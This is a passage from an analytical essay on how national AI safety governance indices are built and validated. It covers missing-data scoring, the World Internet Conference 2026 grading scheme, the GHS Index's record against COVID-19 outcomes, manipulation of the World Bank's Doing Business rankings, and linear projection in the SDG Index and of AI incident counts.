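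The cluster on resources and computing has a similar weakness. It scores the number of notable AI models on a logarithmic scale, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so a country with one model gets the same score as a country with none. The adaptive mean appears to drop that zero, but it would include the 1.07 points earned with a second model. If the other five scores average 4, the second model would lower the cluster score from 4 to 3.5.

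Taiwan shows how much such choices can matter. The study leaves out two of its clusters, economic influence and diplomatic agility, because their main sources don't publish separate figures for Taiwan. It keeps a zero for international participation because it treats Taiwan's exclusion from international processes as a real constraint rather than a gap in the data.

| Treatment of Taiwan | Calculation | Score | Place among 19 |
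|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters left out, zero counted (published) | 20.27 / 4 | 5.07 | 13th |
| Zero for participation left out as well | 20.27 / 3 | 6.76 | 6th |
| Missing clusters counted as zeros | 20.27 / 6 | 3.38 | 19th |

The published treatment is the most defensible of the three, because Taiwan has an economy whether or not the World Bank lists it, and it does take little part in international AI governance. But Taiwan should not be given a single rank when it could come sixth or last depending on how the index's builder reads three cells of a table.

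The participation cluster handles another kind of ambiguity better than the simple count in the *Global Index for AI Safety*. It gives a government 4 points for signing the Paris summit statement of 2025 and 3 for declining to sign, because several governments gave reasons for refusing.

A builder can avoid the adaptive mean's problem by recording "none" and "not known" as different entries. A "none" always counts as zero. For a "not known", the builder can publish the range of possible averages. With scores of 8 and 6 and a third unknown, the average is between 4.7 and 8.

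The study already does this in its main work, the survey of laws. Researchers recorded a "confirmed absence" when they completed a search and found no rule, and marked the coverage as uncertain when they could not complete the search. Using the same two labels in the scoring table would have removed most of the problem with zeros.

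## The World Internet Conference assessment of 2026: grades without a total

A builder who doesn't trust any set of weights can publish the separate results without a total. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report of November 2026, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues grade 24 countries on 22 indicators of how ready each is to govern the most capable AI systems. They don't combine a country's grades into a score, so their assessment is a scoreboard. Some of them also co-wrote the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which did give every country a total.

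The World Internet Conference, an international organisation in Beijing, publishes the assessment. Its founders include Alibaba, Tencent, China's computer emergency response centre and GSMA, an association of mobile operators. The World Internet Conference (2026) plans a new report every year. Experts from the OECD, UNESCO, Huawei and MiniMax, among others, discussed the draft framework with the writers in March.

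The 22 indicators belong to six dimensions: institutions, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, risk monitoring and response, accountability, and international coordination. Of the four broad dimensions of AI safety, the assessment covers governance and international cooperation in most detail. It covers technical safety mainly by recording whether anyone in the country studies and tests AI systems, regardless of the results. It does not cover public trust, and the closest indicator records only whether people can comment on policy, get advice about risks and complain.

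### How a country gets its grade

Each indicator has four to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the country has a national AI strategy. There are 130 facts in total, so the researchers needed 3,120 answers. To count, laws and institutions had to exist on 31 August 2026, and actions such as penalties had to date from January 2024 or later.

The grades are S (the highest), A, B, C and D, each with its own list of conditions. The researchers start at S and work down, and the country gets the first grade whose conditions it meets. These are the conditions for indicator 1.1, on laws, policies and ethical rules.

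| Grade | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A cross-sector AI law, obligations for general-purpose or generative models, rules on AI-generated content, a national strategy, an ethics code, and a penalty, ban or other decision on an AI product |
| A | At least one AI-specific law, rule or bill, and at least one decision or investigation concerning an AI product |
| B | At least one AI-specific law, rule or bill |
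| C | A national strategy and an ethics code |
| D | Anything less |

A country's grade has little to do with how many of the ten facts it meets, as some invented cases show.

| What the country has | Facts met | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for AI in banking, one penalty | 2 | A |
| One bill before parliament, one investigation | 2 | A |
| Cross-sector law, model obligations, strategy, ethics code | 4 | B |
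| Every kind of law, rule and policy on the list, no regulatory action | 8 | B |
| Strategy, ethics code | 2 | C |
| Strategy, one penalty | 2 | D |

The country with the banking rule has a regulator that has acted, so it gets a higher grade than the country with the cross-sector law. This is reasonable, because a law that nobody enforces may not protect anyone. If each fact earned a point, a government could score well just by publishing documents.

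The conditions for an A are not demanding. One regulatory meeting about one product counts as action, and so does a decision by a data-protection or competition authority. A country could get an A with a bill that parliament later rejects and a privacy investigation into a single chatbot. The assessment describes every S and A as "relatively stable arrangements", which would overstate the stability of that country's arrangements. The requirement for action also disadvantages countries with few AI products to investigate, or with a law too new for anyone to have broken it.

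Strict conditions make more sense for incident reporting. An A requires an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of officials handling an actual incident. A country without the legal duty can't get more than a B, whereas an average would let a good channel make up for the missing duty.

Choosing conditions is still a value judgement, just as choosing weights is. For example, an ethics code can raise a country's grade on indicator 1.1 only if the country has no AI rules or already meets every other condition for an S.

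Some results look unintended. Indicator 5.4 covers mutual recognition of certification, along with cross-border disputes and enforcement. A country that has signed a mutual recognition arrangement and a regulatory cooperation agreement but has nothing else the indicator lists gets a D, because the two agreements count only towards an S. On safety research, a country without a national research programme, an official risk framework or an official report gets a C whether it has published one paper or thousands.

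A country also gets an A for testing if a developer based there publishes the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and of tests on AI agents. It gets the A even if its government has done nothing and the model failed the tests.

The assessment's rules of evidence are better than those of the *Global Index for AI Safety*. The EU's AI Act counts for France, Germany and Italy, general cybersecurity laws do not count, and the researchers had to base every judgement on a primary source. But the appendix doesn't print the 3,120 answers, so outsiders cannot check why a country got its grade.

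### What the grades show

Countries do best at setting standards and monitoring risks, and worst at controlling how AI systems are deployed. The table gives the results for seven of the 22 indicators.

| Indicator | Countries with an S or A | What an A requires |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | About two thirds | National AI standards, participation in the international standards committee, and a testing scheme, recent update or plan |
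| Monitoring risks | About two thirds | An official monitor, a risk report, and regular reports or warnings |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half | A law, rule or bill, and regulatory action |
| Safety research | Nearly half | A national research body or programme, funding or an official risk method, and a published report |
| Responding to incidents | About 40% | An emergency plan, coordination or follow-up, and an exercise or actual response |
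| Reporting incidents | About a quarter | A channel, a legal duty, and a record of handling an incident |
| Controlling deployment | About a fifth | Approval or mitigation rules, a way to suspend systems, and an actual suspension, withdrawal or restriction |

Of 24 countries, two thirds is 16, a quarter is six and a fifth is about five. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues conclude that most countries have built institutions but still lack much of the capacity to test AI systems, verify companies' claims and hold anyone responsible.

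That may well be right, but an A is harder to get on some indicators than on others. For standards and monitoring, an A requires only documents, publications and committee membership. A country can meet the condition for national standards by adopting an international one unchanged. The report gives shares below 30 per cent for six indicators. An A requires an actual intervention, investigation, incident or exercise on five of them, and enforcement or formal guidance on the sixth. If an A for standards required evidence that companies follow them, the share would probably be far below two thirds.

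So the figures are evidence that governments write more rules than they apply. They are weaker evidence that governments are better at one subject than another. A low share isn't always alarming, because a regulator that checks systems carefully before release may never need to withdraw one, and would then miss an A for deployment control.

The weak result on incident reporting is harder to excuse, because AI systems fail in every country that uses them widely. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries have stable arrangements for sharing risk information across borders. Zeng Yi, a co-lead of the report, told Guangming Online (2026) that countries should notify one another of safety incidents, so that the same incident does not recur in one country after another while each designs its own safeguards.

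Yes-or-no facts also don't show differences in scale. In *蓝皮书里的人工智能时代新变局*, 李 (2026) reports that 1,112 generative AI services had completed China's official filing process by the end of August 2026. A filing scheme that covered only one service would also be recorded as a "yes".

### What is gained and lost without a total

The appendix rules out dimension scores, country totals and rankings. One advantage is that nobody has to decide how much good standards should compensate for poor incident reporting. The grades are also more useful to a government than a total such as 61 out of 100, because a ministry with a B for incident reporting can compare its arrangements with the conditions for an A and see, for example, that it needs a legal duty to report.

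Omitting a total also has a diplomatic advantage. According to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026), about 1,800 delegates from 138 countries and regions gathered for the November summit, where the organisers planned to release the report. The organisers therefore had a reason to avoid ranking some of their guests last. The report also recommends joint testing, shared incident reports and training for countries with fewer resources, and a league table might make governments less willing to take part.

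The main loss is that readers cannot easily tell whether one country is better prepared than another. The report contains 528 grades, and without weights the only safe comparison is between two countries where one does at least as well as the other on all 22 indicators. Suppose that the indicators are unrelated, and that a strong country has a 90 per cent chance of matching or beating a weak one on each. The chance that it does so on all of them is:

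0.9²² ≈ 10%

Real grades are correlated, so clear cases are probably more common than that, but many pairs would remain undecided. Leaving a pair undecided is right when the two countries have similar grades, but unhelpful when one country is ahead on 20 indicators and slightly behind on two, since almost any reasonable weights would rank that country first.

Readers can still calculate a total, because a chart in the report gives each country's grades and anyone can convert them into points. The result depends on how many points each grade is worth. For example, an invented country with eleven As and eleven Ds could score above or below another with 22 Bs, depending on the points chosen.

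| Method | Eleven As, eleven Ds | 22 Bs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of grades that are S or A | 50% | 0% |
| 4 points for an S, 3 for an A, 2 for a B, 1 for a C | 33 of 88 | 44 of 88 |

Readers may treat grades as a ranking, and governments may advertise them. In 2024, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) began to sort countries into five tiers in its Global Cybersecurity Index so that it could focus more on each country's progress. Computer Weekly described the tiers as a system to "rank countries". Egypt's telecoms regulator, NTRA, announced in *Egypt classified in Tier 1 according to ITU-Global Cybersecurity Index* (2024) that Egypt was among the 46 countries in the top tier and one of only 12 with a full 100 points. A profile of 22 grades is harder to advertise than a single tier, but a government could still publicize how many S grades it received.

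### Charts that pool the grades

The report's own charts partly do what its appendix rules out. One of them gives the share of grades in each dimension that are S or A. For technical safety and evaluation, which has four indicators, the calculation is:

share = number of S and A grades / (24 countries × 4 indicators)

This is a dimension score for the 24 countries together, with equal weights for the four indicators. It also counts an S the same as an A and a B the same as a D, so the result would not change if a country improved from D to B on every indicator.

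Another chart pools the grades by income group and supports the finding that richer countries lead in "overall readiness". That finding requires combining the dimensions, but the report doesn't explain how it does this. If every grade counts equally, a dimension with four indicators makes up 18 per cent of the whole and one with three makes up 14 per cent.

Group averages are less risky than country totals in some ways, since they don't put any one government in last place and errors in individual grades partly cancel out. But if there is no good way to weigh red-teaming against public consultation for one country, averaging over thirteen doesn't provide one. It would be sounder to check whether the high-income group leads on all six dimensions. If it does, it would lead under any weights, and the assessment could report that without calculating an overall level.

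The finding that the two poorer groups do about equally well is much less secure, because the lowest-income group consists only of Egypt, Ethiopia and India, which have 66 grades between them. Replacing one of them with a country that has eight fewer S and A grades would lower the group's share of S and A grades by 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the same change among the 13 high-income countries.

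A third chart links the indicators to five kinds of risk and, for each risk, averages the shares of countries graded S or A on its indicators. Criminal misuse and catastrophic risk have five indicators each, three of them shared. Based on the rounded shares in the text, both averages are a little over a third. Monitoring, one of the strongest indicators, is listed under misuse but not under catastrophic risk, where it seems just as relevant. Adding it to catastrophic risk would raise that average to roughly 40 per cent, and removing it from misuse would lower the misuse average to below 30. The chart therefore can't show which of these two risks countries are better prepared for.

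### When "No" means that nobody found anything

A "No" in the assessment means that the researchers found no evidence of an arrangement in the sources they searched. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement may still exist, but the grade is the same either way, so a country can get a low grade for not publicizing what it does. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* also relies on publicly verifiable evidence wherever possible, and does not claim to capture every undocumented initiative.

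A "No" is more misleading for some facts than for others. Laws, public registers and complaints channels have to be public to work, so a careful search that finds nothing is almost proof that they don't exist. But security agencies may have good reasons to keep emergency exercises secret. Participation in a joint exercise is a condition for an A on cross-border information sharing, so secrecy may partly explain the low share on that indicator.

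Suppose that half of all countries have a certain arrangement, and that researchers find 95 per cent of the existing ones in open countries and 60 per cent in closed countries. The chance that the arrangement exists after a "No" is then:

open country: (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) = 5%

closed country: (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5) = 29%

The same answer is six times as likely to be wrong about the closed country.

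Grading by conditions can make this worse. An A for incident reporting requires three facts. Suppose two countries meet all three, and researchers have an independent chance of finding each fact, 95 per cent in the open country and 60 per cent in the closed one. The open country would get its A 86 per cent of the time (0.95³) and the closed one 22 per cent (0.60³). If each fact earned a point instead, the closed country would get 60 per cent of the points on average. The problem nearly disappears when any one of several facts is enough for the grade. A closed country with all six kinds of AI law or rule under indicator 1.1 would almost certainly get credit for at least one.

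Secrecy has the opposite effect in the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, where a government avoids the penalty if its misuse of AI stays hidden. Treating missing evidence as absence helps closed countries when the evidence would count against them and hurts them when it would count in their favour. The harm to closed countries is easier to accept in a safety index, because it gives governments a reason to publish what they do.

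But some governments are hard to research without being secretive. A ministry may have an outdated website, or put its guidance in a printed circular that no foreign researcher will see. The World Internet Conference assessment notes that disclosure and access to official websites vary between countries, so a low grade for a poor country could partly reflect the state of its websites. The assessment also selected its 24 countries partly for the availability of public information, so the least transparent countries are probably not in the sample.

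The researchers could distinguish between what a country is confirmed to lack and what is unknown, as the study of middle powers did in its survey of laws. Letter grades would make this uncertainty easy to publish. A country with a reporting channel and a legal duty to report, but no public record of handling an incident, could get "B, possibly A". Its government could then resolve the uncertainty by publishing a record, if it has one.

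## Whether national scores predict results: pandemic preparedness and Doing Business

Nobody has yet shown that a composite score of national AI safety predicts how much harm a country will avoid. Most of these indices are less than three years old, and there is no agreed measure of harm to test them against. The nearest evidence comes from country indices in other fields.

An index has predictive validity if countries' scores match later results. The Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) ranked countries by how well prepared they were for epidemics, and COVID-19 tested it within months. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking offers a different warning, because it lasted long enough for governments to care a great deal about their rank.

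### The GHS Index in the first months of COVID-19

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security launched the Global Health Security (GHS) Index in October 2019. It covered 195 countries and, like most AI indices, mainly measured readiness. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, according to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). The United States came first with 83.5, ahead of the United Kingdom (77.9) and the Netherlands (75.6).

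The first comparisons with pandemic outcomes reflected badly on the Global Health Security Index. In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) ranked 36 OECD members as of 15 May 2020 on cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of patients who had recovered, then averaged the four ranks.

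| Country | Preparedness rank, 2019 (of 195) | Results rank, May 2020 (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 35 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 36 |
| Australia | 4 | 2 |
| South Korea | 9 | 3 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 1 |
| Slovakia | 52 | 5 |

Across all 36 countries the rank correlation was −0.41, so countries that ranked higher for preparedness tended to do worse.

The results ranking was itself a crude composite index. A country that tested more people scored better on tests but worse on cases, because it found more of them. The recovery rate was 0.45 per cent in the United Kingdom and 124 per cent in New Zealand, so it didn't measure the share of patients who got better. The GHS Index still predicts the results poorly when the recovery rate is left out, because the same five countries are at the bottom, including the three that the index had ranked highest.

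The result can depend on the date of the comparison, so someone who chose the date afterwards could report success, failure or no relationship. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with COVID-19 death rates in the United Kingdom and the major EU countries. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The relationship had disappeared by December 2020 and then reversed. In July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates, as the index's makers would have hoped, with a correlation of −0.55.

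### Why adjusting for under-reporting and age changed the answer

Countries with good laboratories and death registers identify more of their COVID-19 deaths, so preparedness can raise the recorded toll. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that higher preparedness scores were associated with lower infection and death rates once the analysis accounted for how completely countries recorded infections and deaths. Excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected without the pandemic, avoids much of this problem because it includes COVID-19 deaths that no doctor diagnosed.

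Age also distorts the comparison. COVID-19 mostly killed old people, and well-prepared countries tend to be rich and to have older populations. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, therefore divided each country's excess deaths by the deaths it would have had if each age group had died at the American rate:

mortality ratio = excess deaths / sum over age groups of (American COVID-19 death rate × population)

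Two invented countries of a million people each illustrate the effect. People aged 65 or older make up 20 per cent of the population in the well-prepared country and 3 per cent in the poorly prepared one. Officials in the poorly prepared country record only a tenth of the deaths. The reference death rates are 10 per 1,000 for people aged 65 or older and 0.5 per 1,000 for everyone else.

| | Well prepared, older | Poorly prepared, younger |
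|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths | 1,800 | 120 |
| Excess deaths | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Expected deaths at reference rates | 2,400 | 785 |
| Mortality ratio | 0.75 | 1.53 |

The well-prepared country did 15 times worse on recorded deaths and 1.5 times worse on excess deaths, but about twice as well on excess deaths after the age adjustment.

Ledesma and colleagues found a similar reversal across 183 countries for 2020 and 2021. Before adjusting for age, the correlation between the index and excess mortality was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero, but after adjusting it was −0.39. Among countries with the same income per head, a score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower (the world average ratio was 1.79).

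### How far the later result can be trusted

The result depends on the source of the excess-death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist, the relationship disappeared. For countries that scored below 40, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Many of these countries don't reliably register deaths, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models.

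Ledesma and colleagues prefer the institute's figures because the other two seem to rely more on recorded COVID-19 deaths, which leave out many deaths in poorly prepared countries. This is reasonable, but it means the favourable result depends largely on estimates of unrecorded deaths. If a model estimates deaths partly from features that also raise a country's index score, such as good healthcare, the model could create some of the correlation. Several members of the team also work for NTI, though the team published the unfavourable results too.

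*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used estimates from the same institute and still found no meaningful association. It covered 177 countries and also adjusted for age and under-reporting, but it analysed infections separately from the share of infected people who died, and it allowed for other differences such as body weight, smoking and air pollution. Countries with higher trust in government and in other people tended to have fewer infections, but those with higher preparedness scores did not. Both teams made defensible choices, so it is hard to say that either has settled the matter.

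The newest test suggests that the index partly measures how rich and well run a country is. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Overall, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. Splitting a small sample makes any relationship harder to detect, so these results don't rule out a benefit from preparedness. But advanced economies score about 10 points higher on average, which could explain much of the overall pattern.

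The correlations that Ledesma and colleagues report for parts of the index point the same way.

| Part of the GHS Index | Correlation with the mortality ratio |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Risk environment (political, social and economic conditions) | −0.59 |
| Whole index | −0.39 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| Health system | −0.29 |
| Exercises of response plans | −0.12 |
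| Healthcare access | +0.14 |

Government effectiveness alone predicted deaths better than the whole index did, accounting for about 36 per cent of the variation in the mortality ratio compared with about 15 per cent for the index. Emergency exercises, which also count in the World Internet Conference assessment of AI governance, were almost unrelated to the mortality ratio.

### The American exception

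After the adjustments, the United States had only the 41st lowest mortality ratio of the 57 high-income countries, although it had the highest preparedness score of all. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that its risk environment, which ranked 30th in the same group, may be a main reason. States followed different strategies, early rules delayed testing, and officials gave mixed messages.

*The U.S. and COVID-19*, published by the GHS Index team in April 2020, had offered a similar explanation. It pointed out that the United States had scored zero on public confidence in government and ranked 175th on access to healthcare. The country still had the world's highest health-system score and highest total, because its laboratories and disease surveillance compensated for those weaknesses. The United States leads the *Global Index for AI Safety* in much the same way, despite its government's zero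 for existential safety.

The explanation is plausible, but the makers offered it after the event. With 85 sub-indicators, they could have found a low score to explain almost any country's failure. They were probably right about public confidence, which was associated with lower mortality across countries. Their case for access to healthcare is weaker because it showed no such association.

If an index accounts for 15 per cent of the variation in results, some highly ranked countries will do badly, so an exception of this size shouldn't be surprising. A government that takes first place as reassurance is misreading the score, even if the index has some predictive validity.

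### What happened to Doing Business

From the early 2000s, Doing Business scored economies on how their rules affected companies, including how long it took to start a business. The World Bank (2020) said the indicators should help countries "generate reform momentum". They attracted governments' attention, but this became a problem, and in September 2021 the World Bank (2021) ended the report after reviews of altered data in the 2018 and 2020 editions.

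*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed account. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for it. In the draft of the 2018 edition, China had fallen from 78th place to 85th. Its score had improved, but nearby countries had improved more. Chinese officials had been complaining about the country's rank for months, while the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital.

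According to Machen and colleagues, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to calculate China's rank with data from Hong Kong included, which would have put it 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected that idea for political reasons. Her team considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have helped other countries too. Staff finally looked for answers they could change with some justification and little effect on other countries. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes. China's score rose by almost a point, and the country returned to 78th place.

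The investigators found no evidence that Kim directly ordered improper changes. Georgieva rejected the findings about her own role, in a statement that *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes.

World Bank staff raised Saudi Arabia's score in the 2020 edition of Doing Business so that the country would overtake Jordan as the most improved economy. The Saudi government was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that Doing Business measured. Staff also withheld credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan. After the Bank corrected the data, Saudi Arabia was no longer the most improved economy and Azerbaijan was among the ten most improved, as BloombergQuint reported in *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*.

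A change of less than one point therefore made a difference of seven places. AI indices also have clusters of close scores, and many of their inputs are judgement calls, such as whether a research centre counts as a safety institute. Someone could probably raise a particular country's rank through these judgements without entering any false data.

### Reforms aimed at the ranking

BusinessWorld reported that an expert panel that reviewed Doing Business also heard of "multiple cases" in which governments had tried to influence the scores by pressuring the lawyers, accountants and other professionals who supplied the data.

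Changing the rules was a more respectable way for a government to raise its score. Doing Business collected its data from one or two cities per country and relied on professionals' answers, so a government could earn points for a new procedure that most firms never used. The review panel (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021, *Doing Business*) recommended measuring what a representative range of firms experienced in practice, as well as the rules. Some of the World Bank's staff evidently shared the concern. One manager described an unwritten rule that let staff withhold credit for suspect reforms, and they had once frozen Uzbekistan's data.

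There is good evidence that governments targeted the ranking itself. After the 2018 edition, for example, the Bank and Chinese officials set up advisory projects to improve China's results. It is harder to say how many reforms changed only the rules, because Doing Business didn't systematically compare the rules with firms' experience. Some reforms adopted to raise a ranking may still have helped companies.

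Reforms of this kind can weaken an index's predictive validity even if every answer in it is true. Suppose that 20 countries have a law on reporting AI incidents and 16 of them enforce it. An index then starts awarding points for such laws, and 20 more countries pass one, but only four of them enforce it. The share of countries with a law that enforce it falls from 80 to 50 per cent. A test on data from before the index existed would therefore overstate how well having a law predicts enforcement afterwards.

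### What a test of an AI safety index would need

The first requirement is to fix the scores before the outcomes occur. Ledesma and colleagues mainly used the 2021 edition of the GHS Index to explain deaths from January 2020 onwards, but they got nearly identical results with the 2019 edition, which removes most of the doubt about timing. The builders of an AI index could avoid the problem by naming one edition in advance and publishing the results they expect. The average for African countries is now 41.5, up from 32.4 in 2021, according to the GHS Index's *AHS Index 2026 In Brief* (2026). The index's makers, or anyone else, could now record the outcomes they expect from these scores in the next epidemic.

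Researchers would also have to define the outcome in advance. They might choose injuries from AI used in medicine, money lost to AI-assisted fraud, or failures of essential services. They would have to decide whether a harm belongs to the country where it happens or to the country whose company built the system. A score for national readiness should presumably predict the former. If they tested 12 unrelated outcomes and picked the best, a worthless index would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one statistically significant result:

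1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Outcome data based on press coverage, such as the OECD's incident monitor, would make countries with a free press appear to suffer more harm, just as countries with good laboratories appeared to suffer more from COVID-19. Better sources would be compulsory reports from hospitals and banks, random inspections of AI systems in use, and surveys that ask people in every country the same questions about harm. Compulsory reports would also be biased if only some countries enforced them. For fraud, researchers could compare total losses with the earlier trend, as studies of excess mortality do with deaths, but they would still have to separate AI from other causes.

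Comparisons of AI incidents between countries need to adjust for exposure to AI, just as comparisons of pandemic deaths need to adjust for age. A country with 200 serious incidents and 40 million regular users has five incidents per million users, while one with 50 incidents and five million users has ten per million. A fuller adjustment would calculate expected incidents separately for each kind of use, since a hospital's diagnostic system and a student's chatbot carry different risks.

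The index should then have to predict results better than a simple alternative, such as income per head or government effectiveness. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre cites a finding that the share of deaths from communicable diseases fell by 4.8 per cent for each 10-point rise in the 2019 GHS Index. But rich countries tend to score higher on the index, and they have fewer such deaths whatever their epidemic plans contain. AI indices also tend to favour rich countries, so they could pass a test that doesn't account for income for the same reason.

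Most of the AI indices cover too few countries to test reliably whether their scores predict outcomes. If the true correlation were as strong as the GHS Index's −0.39, a study of the 40 countries in the *Global Index for AI Safety* would have about a 70 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. With the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference assessment, the chance would be slightly less than half. The 135 countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI would almost certainly be enough, if comparable outcome data existed for all of them.

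For Doing Business, Machen and colleagues recommended having regular outside audits, giving other researchers access to the underlying data, and keeping draft rankings within the team until publication. An AI index should adopt all three, and its builders should not sell governments advice on how to improve their scores.

Even a well-designed test would mostly cover harms common enough to count. COVID-19 reached almost every country, which made comparison possible, but it was only one pandemic, and different countries might have fared better against a different virus. A catastrophic AI failure could be even rarer and could spread across borders regardless of countries' scores. An index that predicted fraud losses well might be no use for predicting that risk.

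## Whether annual progress can be projected in a straight line

The Sustainable Development Goals Index (SDG Index), though not a measure of AI safety, is probably the best-known index that projects national scores in a straight line. It scores countries from 0 to 100 on the 17 goals that United Nations members adopted in 2015 and aimed to reach by 2030. Its projections of whether a country will reach the goals on time use linear extrapolation, which assumes that a score keeps changing by the same number of points each year.

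### How the SDG Index decides who is on track

According to the Sustainable Development Report's *Methodology* (2026), the index compares two rates for each indicator. One is the average number of points a country has gained per year since 2015. The other is the number it had to gain per year from 2015 to reach the target by 2030:

past rate = (score in 2025 − score in 2015) / 10

needed rate = (target − score in 2015) / 15

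Suppose a country scored 50 in 2015 and 60 in 2025, and its target is 70 by 2030. It has gained 1 point a year, but meeting the target requires an average of 1.33 points a year from 2015 to 2030. If its progress continues in a straight line, it will score 65 in 2030, 5 points short of the target.

The index sorts the results into four categories.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| On track or maintaining achievement | The past rate is enough to reach the target by 2030, or the country already meets the target |
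| Moderately improving | The score is rising, but too slowly |
| Stagnating | The score is hardly rising, or the country meets the target but has slipped since 2015 |
| Decreasing | The score is moving in the wrong direction |

Measuring the needed rate from 2015 makes the shortfall look smaller than it is. The example country has progressed at 75 per cent of that rate, but to gain the remaining 10 points in five years it must now progress twice as fast as before.

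A ten-year average can also hide a recent fall. A country that scored 40 in 2015, 62 in 2024 and 60 in 2025 has gained an average of 2 points a year, the rate it needs to reach 70. It therefore counts as on track, even though it lost 2 points in the latest year. The index is designed this way because a single year's change may be temporary. The test for the world as a whole is stricter, because an indicator has to be improving over both the long term and the latest year.

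*The SDG Index and Dashboards* (Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues, 2026) finds that 16.5 per cent of the targets are on track worldwide and that, at current rates, the world will reach none of the 17 goals by 2030. China ranks 49th with 74.7 points and the United States 45th with 75.3, but Fuller and colleagues expect China to overtake the United States in the coming years.

### The case for a line, and what it assumes

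The main argument for a straight-line projection is that anyone can check it with a calculator. Open SDG's *Progress Measurement Methodology for the Sustainable Development Goals* explains that Statistics Canada chose a similar method for measuring progress because it wanted something consistent and easy for a broad audience to interpret. A more complicated model would give its builders more ways to adjust a country's forecast.

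Straight-line projections also work fairly well over short periods, because most curves are nearly straight over a short stretch. The evidence over longer periods is mixed. Kharas and McArthur (2024) looked for changes in the pace of progress on the goals since 2015. They found no change for eight indicators, signs of a slowdown for nine, and a clear acceleration for a few, including access to electricity. Extending the earlier trends would have been about right for the first eight and too optimistic for the next nine.

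A straight line rests on five assumptions, and the SDG Index meets some of them better than others.

- **The scale stays fixed.** Many of the index's targets are absolute, such as zero poverty, so one country's score doesn't fall because others improve.
- **The indicators stay the same.** They change between editions, so the index's builders recalculate earlier years with the current indicators.
- **There is room below the ceiling.** Finland leads with 87.4 points and can gain at most 12.6 more.
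- **Measurement error is small.** The Sustainable Development Report advises against reading anything into differences of two or three places.
- **Nothing reverses the trend.** Brazil dropped steadily in the ranking for eight years, then began to climb sharply in 2023.

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, poorer countries were catching up with rich ones to some extent, but the pandemic reversed this trend. The Sustainable Development Report's *The SDG Index and Dashboards*, in an edition published after the pandemic began, projected past growth rates in a straight line and found that the gap between high-income and low-income countries would be wider in 2030 than in 2015. The same method therefore gave opposite results within a few years.

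### AI incidents before and after 2022

The *Global Index for AI Safety* takes its incident counts from the OECD's monitor. A straight line fits the first four years of counts well, and every count is within 31 incidents of it.

| Year | Incidents *Global Index for AI Safety* reports | Line fitted to 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 441 | 426 |
| 2020 | 376 | 407 |
| 2021 | 405 | 387 |
| 2022 | 366 | 368 |
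| 2023 | 3,902 | 348 |
| 2024 (to October) | 7,979 | 328 |

This line, drawn at the end of 2022, would have predicted a slow decline in incidents. By October 2024, the count for that year was already 24 times the prediction. Waiting another year would not have helped much, because a line fitted to 2019–2023 predicts about 3,170 incidents for 2024, fewer than in 2023.

The growth in actual harm from AI is much harder to measure, because the monitor's count of incidents also rises when journalists write more about AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the count can rise even as the share falls. For example, if 1 per cent of 40,000 AI news events are incidents, the count is 400. If the number of events grows to a million and the share falls to 0.8 per cent, the count is 8,000.

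A falling share doesn't show that AI became safer, though, because the total also includes news about investment and new products. A second count gives a better idea of the problem. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit media reports, rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. By 2024 that count was 2.25 times its 2022 level, while the OECD count was almost 22 times its 2022 level. The smaller figure may be too low because volunteers can process only so many reports, but some of the difference surely comes from how the two projects find and count incidents.

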